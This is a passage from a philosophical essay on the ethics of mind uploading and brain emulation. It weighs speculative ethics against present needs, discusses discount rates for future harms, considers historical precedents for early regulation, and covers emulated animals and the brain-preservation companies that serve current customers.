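Multiplying chances by stakes can also produce absurd results. Suppose an enthusiast says there may one day be 10¹⁵ uploads, and that an ethicist who starts now has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them all from misery. On average, that ethicist would help a million people, which makes the 7 hospital patients look trivial. Someone else can then propose 10²⁰ uploads, or an unrelated problem with even more victims, and attention would go to whoever names the largest number.

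Hansson uses the term "mere possibility argument" for an argument that draws a conclusion only from the fact that an action might have some result. He thinks such arguments are occasionally good. If a visitor to a weapons factory picks up a newly made pistol and puts it to his head for fun, "it may be loaded" is reason enough to stop him. But people can invent an unlimited number of them for or against almost anything, and the ones people hear are a biased sample, particularly when only one side of a dispute has passionate supporters.

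He proposes asking whether any evidence or plausible mechanism supports the possibility, and whether the opposite possibility is just as likely. No study can prove with absolute certainty that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine never contributes to autism. In that sense it is also possible that the vaccine protects against autism, or that strawberry ice cream causes it. In 1969 some people feared that "polywater", an alleged new form of water, would convert all the natural water on Earth and end life. Its supposed properties were chemically implausible, and scientists soon showed that it didn't exist.

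The enthusiast's one-in-a-billion chance fails this test. An ethicist who starts now might also persuade people to adopt a bad rule that makes 10¹⁵ uploads miserable. If there is no reason to think either outcome is more likely, the two cancel out.

Hansson's test doesn't settle what to do about a tiny chance that good evidence supports. A simple rule of ignoring every chance below some threshold, such as one in a million, can mean ignoring a large combined risk. If a million independent dangers each have a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, the chance that at least one of them occurs is 63 percent.

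The median neuroscientist gives a 10 percent chance of a human emulation by 2075, so the case for giving uploading some attention doesn't depend on such tiny chances. In the worked example, one more ethicist has about a one-in-70,000 chance of sparing any particular upload from mistreatment. That chance is small, but so is the chance that a safer road junction will save any particular driver. The case for some attention therefore doesn't rely on there being trillions of future minds. People who want to make uploading one of the world's top priorities usually do assume such numbers, and they should show where those numbers come from.

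### What work on uploading displaces

Probably very few ethicists work on uploading. Few people work even on brain emulation, and the best-known philosophers who write about uploading, such as Chalmers, spend most of their time on other subjects. The main American society for bioethics has well over a thousand members. If all the work on uploading added up to twenty full-time posts, stopping it would free less time than the society's members would add by each working an extra hour a week.

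King and colleagues would still object. They treat moral reflection as a scarce good that should be distributed justly, so work on imaginary problems takes attention away from people who suffer now from famine, exploitation or poor health. Taken strictly, this argument would rule out far more than speculation, since ethicists would also have to stop working on deep-brain stimulation, which affects many fewer people than famine does.

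Their best example of crowding out, the debate about stem cells, also concerned a present issue. It concentrated on the moral status of embryos and left the exploitation of women, the consent of donors and the ownership of cell lines largely unexamined. But scientists were already destroying embryos, as King and colleagues acknowledge. A ban on speculative ethics would not have prevented this crowding out, because one present issue had displaced others.

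It also matters what writers on uploading would otherwise do. In response to Roache's cave example, King and colleagues note that nobody can send a rescue team abroad to work on sanitation instead. Similarly, a specialist in personal identity who stopped writing about uploading might well turn to teleportation, which would not help the hospital patients.

The closest experimental evidence comes from a similar dispute about AI. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three online experiments to test whether such talk distracts people. The 10,800 participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. They worried much more about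 the present harms, and the catastrophic headlines didn't change that. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones.

This is decent evidence about the public but weaker evidence about ethicists. A person can worry about one thing without worrying less about another, but a researcher who spends a year on one book can't spend that year on another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) is more relevant because it examines attention to AI's present harms, which has held steady or grown as talk of catastrophe has increased. It acknowledges that this talk may still have drawn some attention away from present harms. AI itself was also becoming more prominent, which would have drawn attention to all its risks, and present harms might have received even more without the competition.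 Uploading has had no comparable surge of interest.

Speculation can do harm however little time it takes. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described self-replicating machines that might turn the world into "grey goo". The image dominated the public's idea of nanotechnology for years, and Drexler later said that researchers resented it and that it was interfering with their work. A few vivid articles about enslaved uploads could do similar damage to brain mapping, which may help people with neurological diseases whether or not anyone is ever uploaded.

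### When bioethicists defend speculation

Bioethicists have recently begun to describe what good speculation looks like. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, defend speculation partly as a way to see present problems more clearly. One of their examples is Horn's work on artificial wombs, which can't yet replace pregnancy. Horn imagines them in today's health service, where white women would choose whether to use them and black women would face coercion. This draws attention to inequalities that pregnant women already experience. Speculation about uploading could do the same. For example, imagining a company that owns a customer's brain scan raises the question of who owns the recordings from today's brain implants.

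They also defend speculation as preparation for later practical work, and as worth studying for its own sake as long as it includes a question about what someone ought to do. Whether a laboratory may switch off an emulation in distress would count as bioethics by this standard. Whether a world full of uploads would be good would count as theoretical ethics, which they also value. Writers should say plainly what is and isn't possible today, avoid treating a technology as inevitable, and state the values they take for granted.

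These conditions are sensible, but they address the quality of speculation rather than the amount. A paper could meet all of them even if hundreds of others had already covered its topic. Johnson and Romanis come closer to addressing the amount. They point out that most of the people who will ever live have not yet been born, so issues that may soon be obsolete shouldn't take up all of today's attention. That supports giving the long term a share of attention, but uploading then has to compete for it with pandemics, climate change and everything else that could affect people in the next century.

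Hansson is stricter and thinks speculation does harm in applied ethics whenever it leads people away from urgent problems. Even in pure philosophy, he would accept uploaded minds as counterexamples to a theory of personal identity only if the theory is meant to cover every conceivable conscious being, rather than just the kinds we know. But people deciding whether to pay for brain preservation need a theory that covers uploads, because they need to know whether an upload would be them.

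Ethicists can also save time by building on earlier work. Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025), in *From Nano to Quantum*, worry that the ethics of quantum technology will repeat the mistakes of nanoethics, because stressing novelty helps attract funding but misdirects effort. They recommend starting with what earlier debates established, while watching for what is new. Much of the ethics of uploading could start this way, since doctors already have rules on consent to irreversible surgery, and courts have ruled on who owns tissue taken from a patient. These precedents help little when two copies of the same person both claim that person's house, so ethicists' time is better spent on questions of that kind.

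## Whether harms and benefits count for less because they are far off

An economist could agree that two copies of the same person might one day fight over a house, and that some ethicist has time to study the problem, yet give it almost no weight because the fight won't happen until 2126. Governments reason like this about dams and railways. They multiply each future cost or benefit by a weight that shrinks with delay:

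*weight = 1/(1 + r)^t*

Here *r* is the yearly discount rate and *t* is the number of years until the effect. The table gives the weight of something that happens to an upload 40 or 100 years from now.

| Yearly rate | In 40 years (2066) | In 100 years (2126) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 3% | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.008 |

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, mistreating a hundred uploads in 2126 would count for about as much as mistreating five people today. That would push uploading well down a list of priorities. But premise 2 of the too-far-off argument, that uploading has no claim on attention now, holds only if harms and benefits that far off count for almost nothing. The reason for choosing 3 percent also matters, because most of the usual reasons have nothing to do with time itself.

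### Money, risk and fading influence

John Broome's *Discounting the Future* points out that economists usually discount goods that people buy and sell, while philosophers who object to discounting are thinking of people's well-being. It accepts that there are sound reasons to discount most goods.

Money is the clearest case of something that counts for less when it is far off, because savings earn interest. Suppose a court would award $1 million to an upload mistreated in 2126. If savings grow by 3 percent a year after inflation, a government could cover the award by setting aside about $52,000 today. The philosopher Derek Parfit uses a similar example, about genetic deformities, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*. Compensation for a later injury costs less to arrange, but the injury is just as bad, and the lower cost is irrelevant if nobody sets up the fund.

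Economists also discount because they expect people to get richer, so that an extra dollar will do less good. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, sets out the standard formula, which economists name after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*r = δ + ηg*

Here *δ* is the rate of pure time preference, *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1995) tentatively suggested 1 percent for *δ*, 1.5 for *η* and 1.2 percent for *g*. These give a discount rate of 2.8 percent, almost two-thirds of which comes from the expectation that people will be richer.

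An emulation might not share in that wealth. A company could own it and pay it nothing, and its owners' wealth would not make its pain any milder. If emulations are poorer than people today, the second part of the formula becomes negative, and a dollar spent on them counts for more.

A future harm may also never happen. If civilisation has a 0.1 percent chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting a century is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90. This yearly risk works like a discount rate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) explains, but a very low one. A single large danger instead reduces the weight of all later harms and benefits by the same fraction. Someone who sees a one-in-three chance that AI destroys civilisation within twenty years should multiply that weight by two-thirds, whether the harm or benefit would come in 2066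 or 2126.

The chance that uploads exist to be harmed, by contrast, grows with time. The median neuroscientist in the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave human emulation a 10 percent chance by 2075 and a 50 percent chance by 2125. A legislator who discounts the later date more heavily because it seems less certain is mistaken, because uploads are more likely to exist by then. Parfit makes the general point that some predictions are more likely to be true of the further future.

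Finally, whatever people do now may have no lasting effect. Suppose a law on uploads passed today has a 3 percent chance of being repealed each year. It then has a 30 percent chance of surviving for 40 years and a 5 percent chance of surviving for 100, almost exactly the weights that a 3 percent discount rate gives. But this calculation depends on how long laws last, and it needn't hold for a philosophical argument or a research institute.

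Parfit concludes that people should judge each of these reasons separately, because a single discount rate hides which of them applies. Tarsney reaches much the same view about climate policy in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, finding discount rates at best "a poor proxy" for the moral considerations behind them.

### The case against counting time itself

Pure time preference means giving a harm or benefit less weight simply because it comes later, after allowing for interest, wealth, risk and fading influence. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907) rejected it in *The Methods of Ethics*. He thought that, from an impartial view, when someone lives "cannot affect the value of his happiness". In his view, a utilitarian should care less about effects on posterity only because those effects, and the existence of posterity, are less certain.

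Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, was harsher, calling the practice "ethically indefensible" and a product of weak imagination. He had been more relaxed in an earlier after-dinner talk to friends, where he said that the world would eventually cool and everything would die, but that the present value of this at compound interest "is almost nothing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* leave open whether he had changed his mind or was just being more proper in print.

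Parfit compares time with space. People often owe more to those who live near them, such as their families and fellow citizens, yet nobody proposes to care less about the effects of a policy "at a rate of *n* percent per yard". He also shows how extreme the results become. At 5 percent, one death next year outweighs nearly 300 million deaths in 400 years. (He says a billion, which would take about 425 years.)

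Discounting harms merely because they happen later gives odd results for uploads, because a computer can store an upload and run it later. Suppose a company plans a painful test on one. At a pure discount rate of 3 percent a year, the test would count as about half as bad if the company first stored the file for 24 years, even though the upload would notice no delay and feel exactly the same pain.

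Greaves describes a related argument by the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose that Sarah could live in this century or the next, that her life would go slightly better in the next, and that nobody else would be affected. The later life seems clearly the better outcome, but someone with a pure time preference may have to call it worse.

Pure time preference can also give some living people's welfare less weight than others'. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) considers a rule that discounts people's lifetime welfare at 3 percent a year, with 25 years between generations. Under this rule, the welfare of people over 50 counts twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's. Few politicians would defend this weighting to a young voter, though some would apply the same rate to people living in 2090.

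These arguments have persuaded most philosophers who write on the subject, while economists have more often favoured a positive rate. I find it hard to see why a headache in 2126 should matter less than the same headache today, but there are better arguments for favouring the present than the difference in dates.

### Arrow's argument from excessive sacrifice

Arrow thought it reasonable to treat all generations alike, until he worked out how much the present generation would have to save. An investment today can benefit every later generation, so if all of them count equally, a small gain to each can justify an enormous sacrifice now. In a simple economy where savings earn a constant return *R*, the best share of income to save is:

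*share saved = (R − δ)/(η × R)*

With no pure time preference, *δ* is zero and the share of income people should save is 1/*η*. Arrow took 1.5 as a high estimate of *η*, so they would have to save at least two-thirds. He found this unacceptable and concluded that the rate of pure time preference must be positive, perhaps about 1 percent.

That rate does little to solve his problem. If savings earn 5 percent, it lowers the share from 67 to 53 percent, still far more than most countries save. Greaves notes that some economists respond instead by choosing a higher *η* or assuming faster technical progress, either of which can make the required saving more reasonable without discounting anyone's well-being.

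Parfit's more basic reply is that even if morality doesn't require people to make huge sacrifices for posterity, that doesn't make future lives less important. Suppose that for the same cost, a government could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one later. Neither choice requires more sacrifice than the other, so an objection to excessive sacrifice is no reason to prefer preventing the minor one.

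Even a few dozen full-time researchers on the ethics of uploading would be a negligible expense for a rich country, so Arrow's argument hardly applies to funding them. It would be a good objection to a proposal that governments spend a fifth of national income on creating trillions of happy emulations.

Arrow also cites a more technical argument by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which shows that if the future is endless, no ranking of all possible futures can treat every generation equally and also meet some mild-looking conditions, such as preferring a future that is better for one generation and worse for none. This may be a reason for some discounting, but Greaves credits the economist Partha Dasgupta with pointing out that an arbitrarily small rate is enough. A rate of a billionth of a percent would make no practical difference to how much an upload in 2126 counts.

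### Parents, children and makers

People may favour their own children over strangers, and perhaps a generation may favour its children over distant descendants. Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, calls this "discounting for kinship" and defends it against Parfit's objections. The title alludes to the economist Nicholas Stern. Mogensen recalled in a talk that Stern thought this was the only ethical argument for pure time preference with "some traction".

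I still think Parfit's objections limit what the view can show about uploading. He thinks any discount for kinship should level off, since it would be strange to care more about the fifteenth generation than the sixteenth. Public opinion may follow a similar pattern. Arrow cites a survey in which people valued benefits a hundred years away only slightly more than those two hundred years away. At a constant discount rate of 3 percent a year, the nearer benefits would count 19 times as much.

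Parfit also thinks that special ties don't excuse grave harms. A government may spend more on its own citizens' hospitals than on foreigners', but it may not move nuclear tests to the Indian Ocean so that the fallout kills foreigners instead. Similarly, special ties don't excuse a company that builds emulations likely to suffer. Kinship better justifies merely declining to spend time preventing what such a company might do.

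Special ties are a reason to pay attention to uploads that may be made in the next few decades, since the people companies scan could include today's voters and their children. The ties are weaker for a generic emulation in 2126, which might not descend from anyone in particular. But its makers would have chosen to create a being that depended on them completely, which is much the same reason that parents owe a great deal to their children.

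### Emulations that may never exist

Some people think that beings who don't yet exist, and whose existence depends on our choices, have a weaker claim on us or none. In *Intergenerational Justice*, Howarth (2011) describes a general view of this kind called presentism, which denies future generations full moral standing. Presentists can still care about the future because people alive now care about their descendants, but this reason seldom extends to emulations, since few people will have descendants among them.

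A more moderate view is that people should make existing people happy but have no duty to create more happy people. Sidgwick disagreed, and thought a utilitarian should want as many people as possible if average happiness stayed the same. If he was wrong, the happiness of trillions of possible emulations gives nobody a reason to build them, and enthusiasts lose much of their case for treating uploading as an urgent opportunity.

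It removes much less of the case for preventing harm. Most people who see no duty to create a happy being still think it wrong to create one whose life would be nothing but pain. And once an emulation is running, its existence no longer depends on anyone's choice to create it, so its owner can't use that choice to excuse mistreating it.

The non-identity problem is a harder case. Suppose a lax law leads a company to build emulations whose lives are dull but still worth living, and a strict law would have led it to build different emulations with better lives. The emulations it built can't complain that the lax law made them worse off, because they would never have existed under the strict law. If an act can be wrong only when it makes someone worse off, the lax law wrongs none of them.

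Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject the principle, since the lax law still seems worse. But even someone who accepts the principle can worry about uploads of people who are already alive. Which child a couple has depends on the moment of conception, so almost any policy eventually changes who is born. A girl who is ten today, however, will exist whether or not parliament regulates uploading. If she would survive being uploaded in 2075, a bad law could make her worse off. If the upload would only be a copy, she could still die because she trusted a company's promise that she would survive.

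### A median of 2125 and a chance before 2075

The girl would be 59 in 2075, the year by which the neuroscientists gave human emulation a 10 percent chance. Roughly half of the people alive today are under 31 and would be under 80 then. Few of them could be among the first uploads, but any of them might have to decide whether to sign up, whether to let a parent do so, or how to vote on uploading. Because they are already alive, caring about them doesn't require a theory of what we owe to future generations.

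Human emulation could affect people who are already alive, even though the survey's median date for it is 2125. The neuroscientists' answers imply a 10 percent chance that it arrives by 2075. That chance can't be worked out from the median alone. If emulation had the same small chance of arriving each year, a median of 2125 would imply a 29 percent chance by 2075, and other forecasts with the same median could imply almost none.

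Discounting makes this omission more serious. Suppose, roughly in line with the survey's answers, that human emulation has a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2065, 40 percent in 2100, and 40 percent in 2160, with a 10 percent chance that it comes too late to matter or never. The table compares the weight of an effect at the median date with its average weight across these possibilities.

| Yearly rate | Weight in 2125 | Average weight | Share of the average from the 2065 chance |
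|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.90 | 11% |
| 1% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 19% |
| 3% | 0.054 | 0.084 | 38% |
| 5% | 0.008 | 0.026 | 57% |

At a 5 percent discount rate, someone who uses only the median date underestimates the importance of uploading by a factor of more than three, and over half of the correct figure comes from the one-in-ten chance of an early arrival. So the more heavily people discount the future, the more they should care about early dates. If the neuroscientists didn't allow for the possibility that emulation can't be done, all the average weights are too high, but the shares in the last column stay the same.

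### How high the rate would have to be

A harm in 2075 would count for a thousandth as much as the same harm today only at an annual discount rate of about 15 percent. The rate of pure time preference never exceeds 2 percent in the official and academic studies that Greaves compares. The economist William Nordhaus used 3 percent in earlier work on climate change, but even at that rate a harm in 2075 would count for almost a quarter as much as the same harm today.

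People who aren't sure which discount rate is right have a further reason to avoid weights near zero. Take someone who thinks 0 and 3 percent are equally likely to be right. If a harm today has a weight of 1, a harm in 2126 has a weight of either 1 or 0.05, which averages 0.53. If the harm in 2126 has a weight of 1 instead, a harm today has a weight of either 1 or 19, which averages about 10, so the later harm has 0.10 times the weight of the earlier one. The result depends on which harm is used as the baseline, but neither weight is near zero. Greaves describes how a similar choice led the economists Martin Weitzman and Christian Gollier to opposite conclusions about uncertain discount rates.

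Pure time preference therefore supports premise 2 only weakly, even if we accept such a preference. At the rates economists use, it can justify putting today's patients ahead of uploads in 2126 when the two causes are otherwise close, but it can't justify ignoring uploads. Kinship supports a similar preference, and doubts about duties to possible beings mostly weaken the case for creating emulations. The sceptic could get much stronger support from the claim that our influence fades over time. If nothing people write, fund or enact in 2026 will affect how anyone treats uploads in 2075, then work on the subject now will protect no uploads, even if each counts as much as a person alive today.

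## Whether anything useful can be done decades early

Even if early work on uploads could stay useful, people closer to the time might do it better. If uploading is close by 2075, legislators in the 2060s will probably have seen emulated mice. They will know roughly how much of the original a copied brain keeps, who owns the machines, and what voters think, while people writing in 2026 have to guess.

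This version of the too-far-off argument relies only on later people knowing more, which is almost certainly true.

### What waiting gains, and when it loses

Suppose a legislature has to choose between two rules on uploads, only one of which is right. The right rule is worth 100 points, and the wrong rule or no rule is worth nothing. Today's legislators have a 60 percent chance of choosing correctly. Their successors, who will have watched the first emulations run, would have a 90 percent chance. Deciding permanently now is therefore worth 60 points on average, compared with 90 for waiting.

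But the successors may not be free to act. By then companies may own thousands of emulations and lobby hard against any change. Let *q* be the chance that the successors can still pass the rule they want:

*value of waiting = 90q*

Waiting now beats a permanent early decision only if *q* is above two-thirds. Today's legislators can also pass a provisional rule, which their successors replace if they can and keep if they can't:

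*value of a provisional rule = 90q + 60(1 − q)*

| Chance that successors can still act | Decide now for good | Wait | Provisional rule now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| 80% | 60 | 72 | 84 |
| 50% | 60 | 45 | 75 |
| 20% | 60 | 18 | 66 |

The provisional rule never does worse than waiting in this example, but only because the example assumes that passing it takes no time and that a wrong rule does no harm. Legislators actually spend time on a rule even if uploading never arrives. If uploading has a 10 percent chance of arriving and the successors have even odds of being able to act, the provisional rule gains only 3 points over waiting (0.1 × 30), and legislators should pass it only if the time it takes is worth less than that.

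A wrong rule can also do damage. If it does as much harm as the right one does good, an early rule is worth 20 points instead of 60 (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100). If today's legislators had only a 50% chance of choosing the right rule, an early rule would be worth nothing. So the case for acting early depends on how far above 50% that chance is, and on how hard it will be to change course later.

### Collingridge's dilemma

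David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that people can usually change a technology easily while it is young, but can't yet foresee its effects. Once they can see the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Few people in 1900 could have predicted what cars would do to cities. By the time everyone knew, millions of people lived in suburbs they could leave only by car.

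Collingridge thought people should prefer decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong, rather than rely on better forecasts. A provisional rule is appealing for this reason.

Societies sometimes abandon entrenched technologies. Refrigerators and spray cans all over the world used chlorofluorocarbons when scientists discovered that these gases were destroying the ozone layer, yet rich countries phased out nearly all production within about a decade of signing a treaty in 1987. They could because chemical companies had substitutes to sell. Uploads would be much harder to phase out. If a country had a million of them and decided that making them had been a mistake, switching them off could well amount to killing a million people.

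### What ethicists can know at the research stage

In *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, the philosopher Philip Brey (2012) examines how much ethicists can know about a technology before any products exist. He concedes that while scientists are still working on basic techniques, reflection on the consequences may be "wholly speculative". Ethicists can respond by discussing only generic issues, which will come up in almost any use of the technology. For example, people knew early on that nuclear power would produce radioactive waste, however engineers designed the reactors. Alternatively, ethicists can forecast particular products and uses, which lets them identify more issues but with a greater risk of error.

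Brey prefers forecasting, provided that ethicists consult a wide range of experts and check whether the predictions are plausible. For uploading, though, ethicists can use the generic approach to study many of the problems without knowing when the technology will arrive or who will buy it. The method that may come first destroys the brain. Anyone with access to an emulation's files could copy it, and whoever controlled the computer could alter or erase it. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) compares this dependence to that of a very small child, except that an emulation with an adult's mind might remain dependent for its whole existence.

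Early work on questions about particular uses is more likely to be wasted. A detailed employment code for emulated workers written ten years ago might already look pointless, because other kinds of AI may do those workers' jobs for less.

Foreseeing a problem also doesn't guarantee that anyone will solve it. The first large nuclear power station in the United States opened nearly seventy years ago, and the country still has no permanent repository for the spent fuel from its nuclear power stations. A sceptic can fairly ask what anyone gains from identifying a problem early if politicians will ignore it until it is urgent.

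### How much warning people would get

In his paper modelling when brain emulation might arrive, Sandberg writes that adapting to it "may require significant early and global effort taking decades". He therefore thinks it makes sense even for people who doubt emulation will ever work to watch for signs of progress. How much warning there is depends on which necessary technology arrives last.

If computing power arrives last, people will have plenty of warning. Researchers would emulate small animals first, and everyone could see that the method worked while the human brain was still too large. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. If the computing needed grows in proportion, and computing power per dollar keeps growing tenfold every 6.4 years, a human emulation would follow a mouse emulation after about 20 years:

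*6.4 × log₁₀(1,200) ≈ 20*

That assumes the same budget for both. A government willing to spend a hundred times as much on the human could do it in about seven years.

If neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, the necessary computers will already exist. Sandberg points out that a breakthrough could then come suddenly, perhaps after a long period without visible progress in which society had decided that the field wasn't worth watching. The first successful team might also be able to run many emulations at once. This scenario has become the more worrying one now that the bottleneck has moved towards neuroscience.

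Even after a sudden breakthrough, emulating a human would require a scan of a whole human brain, which would take about ten years with 1,600 fast light microscopes. If a finished scan already existed, there might be only months of warning. A public register of whole-brain human scans would therefore be a cheap source of early warning, and setting one up doesn't require predicting when emulation will arrive.

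Scanning could also be the last technology to arrive. Sandberg suggests that a few brains might then serve as templates for many emulations, so the decisions of those few donors would matter enormously.

How early work should begin depends on how long preparation takes. Britain passed its law on fertility treatment and embryo research in 1990, twelve years after the first birth from in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Suppose a law on uploading also takes twelve years and should be in force before the chance of uploading reaches 10 percent. Work then has to begin by 2063 on the neuroscientists' dates, or by 2038 on the rough calculation that uses Erdil's forecast for AI. If preparation takes thirty years instead, as it might if many countries had to agree, those dates become 2045 and 2020. Waiting is therefore easy to defend for an ordinary national law, but much harder for anything that needs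 worldwide agreement.

### Asilomar, the fourteen-day rule and the Moon

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from two different viruses. Two years later Berg and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on some experiments of this kind, because altered bacteria might spread disease. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to let most of the work resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. For example, researchers would use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as the feared accidents didn't happen.

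People often cite Asilomar as a success for early ethics, but it supports the sceptic's case at least as much. The scientists acted two or three years after the technique appeared, not decades before. They could pause their work because few laboratories used it and no industry yet depended on it. They also left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda.

Embryo research is a better example of a rule made far in advance. Robert Edwards, a co-inventor of IVF, and the lawyer David Sharpe published an article on its ethics and law in 1971, seven years before the first IVF birth. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than fourteen days after fertilisation. At about that point a faint line appears, marking the body's future axis, and the embryo can no longer split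 into twins. Parliament made this limit law in 1990.

For decades the limit made almost no practical difference, because laboratories could rarely keep an embryo alive for much longer than a week. Nobody came close to it until 2016, 32 years after Warnock's committee set it, when two teams kept embryos growing for 12 or 13 days and ended the experiments because of the rule. The limit was simple, and it applied to embryos that scientists already had in their laboratories. It could also be revised, and in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research stopped treating longer experiments as absolutely forbidden and recommended that reviewers consider them case by case.

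The Moon Agreement of 1979 turned out much worse. It called for an international system to govern mining on the Moon once it was about to become feasible. No country that has launched its own astronauts has ratified the agreement, and in 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own whatever they extract in space. Countries that hoped to have a lunar mine someday refused to sign, even though no company had one to defend in 1979. This weakens the argument that the treatment of emulations should be settled early because nobody yet profits from mistreating them.

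A few famous cases can't show how often early work succeeds, but they suggest that a simple limit on something people already handle is more likely to succeed than a plan for running an industry that doesn't exist. By that standard, legislators can leave many questions about uploads until human emulation looks much closer, because nobody needs the answers before then. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, for example, Sandberg wonders whether a contract binds both copies of a person who signed it, and what happens to marriages and votes when people can copy themselves. Some other decisions come up earlier.

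### Emulated animals

Researchers will almost certainly emulate animals before they emulate people. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes assuming that an emulated animal may have the same mental properties as the original, and treating it accordingly. If it would be cruel to pinch a real mouse's tail, researchers shouldn't pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. Sandberg told Live Science that people probably won't agree on whether software can suffer, and that there is no easy way to prove it, so it is better to be cautious. Researchers could give the emulation virtual painkillers or build it without the systems that produce pain.

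A drawback of the second option is that an emulated mouse without pain would be useless for testing painkillers. The rule would still allow painkiller tests on emulated mice that may feel pain, if the same tests would be justified on real mice, and using emulated mice might spare a great many real ones.

The rule changes very little for flies, since scientists are already allowed to do almost anything to a real fly. In September 2026, hobbyists connected models based on the male fruit fly's connectome to hundreds of games and toys, including the rhythm game Beat Saber. Some onlookers worried that people were torturing the flies. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) says that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration had overtrained the model on a single track, and the model made little use of its visual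 input. Since such models are not emulations, the rule hardly applies to them.

Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, agrees that the connectome is unlikely to be sentient and doesn't want the experiments to stop, but he would like people to start practising respect in small ways. He asks what people will do with a connectome taken from a cat or a human baby if they don't respect one taken from a fly. The worry is understandable, but people have long swatted real flies without treating babies the same way.

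Sandberg's rule would make a difference for mice. A laboratory could put a million copies of one emulated mouse through the same painful test without breeding any more animals. Existing law would offer little protection. Chomanski notes that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, the animals that laboratories use most, and that some scholars think the government enforces it poorly. He suggests letting outsiders sue people who abuse animal emulations and keep part of the damages. Plaintiffs would have trouble proving that software had suffered, but a court that adopted Sandberg's rule could presume that it had.

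The first emulations may also be defective. Carboncopies lists as an ethical concern that developers might discard imperfect emulations while selecting the best model. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that the first conscious machines might have severe mental deficits and suffer from them, with nobody to represent them on any ethics committee. A team that tunes a mouse emulation by trial and error could produce thousands of defective emulations before it gets one that works.

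Laboratories that hope to emulate a mouse can prepare now with little effort. They can decide which results would make them treat a model as an emulation, such as matching a living mouse's neural activity on tasks the model was never fitted to. They can also decide who will review painful experiments, and whether to delete or store failed versions. These decisions don't depend on when human uploading arrives, because an emulated mouse might suffer even if human uploading turned out to be impossible. Schons thinks a convincing mouse emulation might come in the 2030s, while the median estimate among neuroscientists is 2065.

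### People who pay for preservation now

Costandi (2026) reports in *Afterlife* that about half a dozen companies offer to preserve people's brains or bodies. The Cryonics Institute in Michigan charges $28,000 to $45,000 and stores more than 250 people. Researchers in the field used to hope that doctors would someday repair and revive the preserved tissue, but Costandi reports that they now tend to favour emulation. The companies' customers are therefore already making decisions about uploading.

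Nectome's history shows that outside scrutiny can have some effect. In 2018 the company was taking deposits for a fatal procedure that it planned to begin on terminally ill customers under anaesthesia. Fortune's *MIT ends contract with Nectome* (2018) reports that the MIT Media Lab ended its contract with the company after *MIT Technology Review* described how Nectome promoted the service. Nectome later recruited Sandberg to assemble an ethics board. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Controversial brain preservation company Nectome seeks second, more ethical, chance*, the board's topics were to include informed consent and what to do if a government demands access to someone's preserved memories.

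By 2026, Nectome said it had preserved a whole pig brain down to individual synapses, starting about ten minutes after the heart stopped. Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026) describes the company's plans to offer the same process to terminally ill people.

What such customers hear about their chances matters a great deal. In its announcement, *Less Dead*, Nectome says its method keeps enough detail that "current neuroscience says long-term memories are preserved". The neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues were much less sure. Their median probability estimate was 41 percent even for an ideally preserved brain.

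The same three researchers have since asked 334 American doctors about the chance of eventual revival. *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?* gives a median answer of 25 percent. But the doctors were judging a case in which a team had preserved the patient within minutes and later tests had shown that the brain was intact. People who sign a contract today can't know that their own case will go so well.

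Customers also need to know that people disagree about whether an upload would be them. Most people surveyed for *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* thought that emulation would mostly or fully count as revival. One remarked that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving this way would, by definition, still be enthusiastic. That is true, but a mere copy would express the same enthusiasm, so it is no evidence that the customer survived.

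The date of uploading does affect a customer's odds, because someone has to look after the brain until then. If storage has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, a brain preserved in 2026 has a 68 percent chance of lasting until 2065 but only a 37 percent chance of lasting until 2125. Storage failed in this way in the 1970s, when several bodies thawed in a vault at a Californian cemetery after the cryonics society responsible for them ran short of money.

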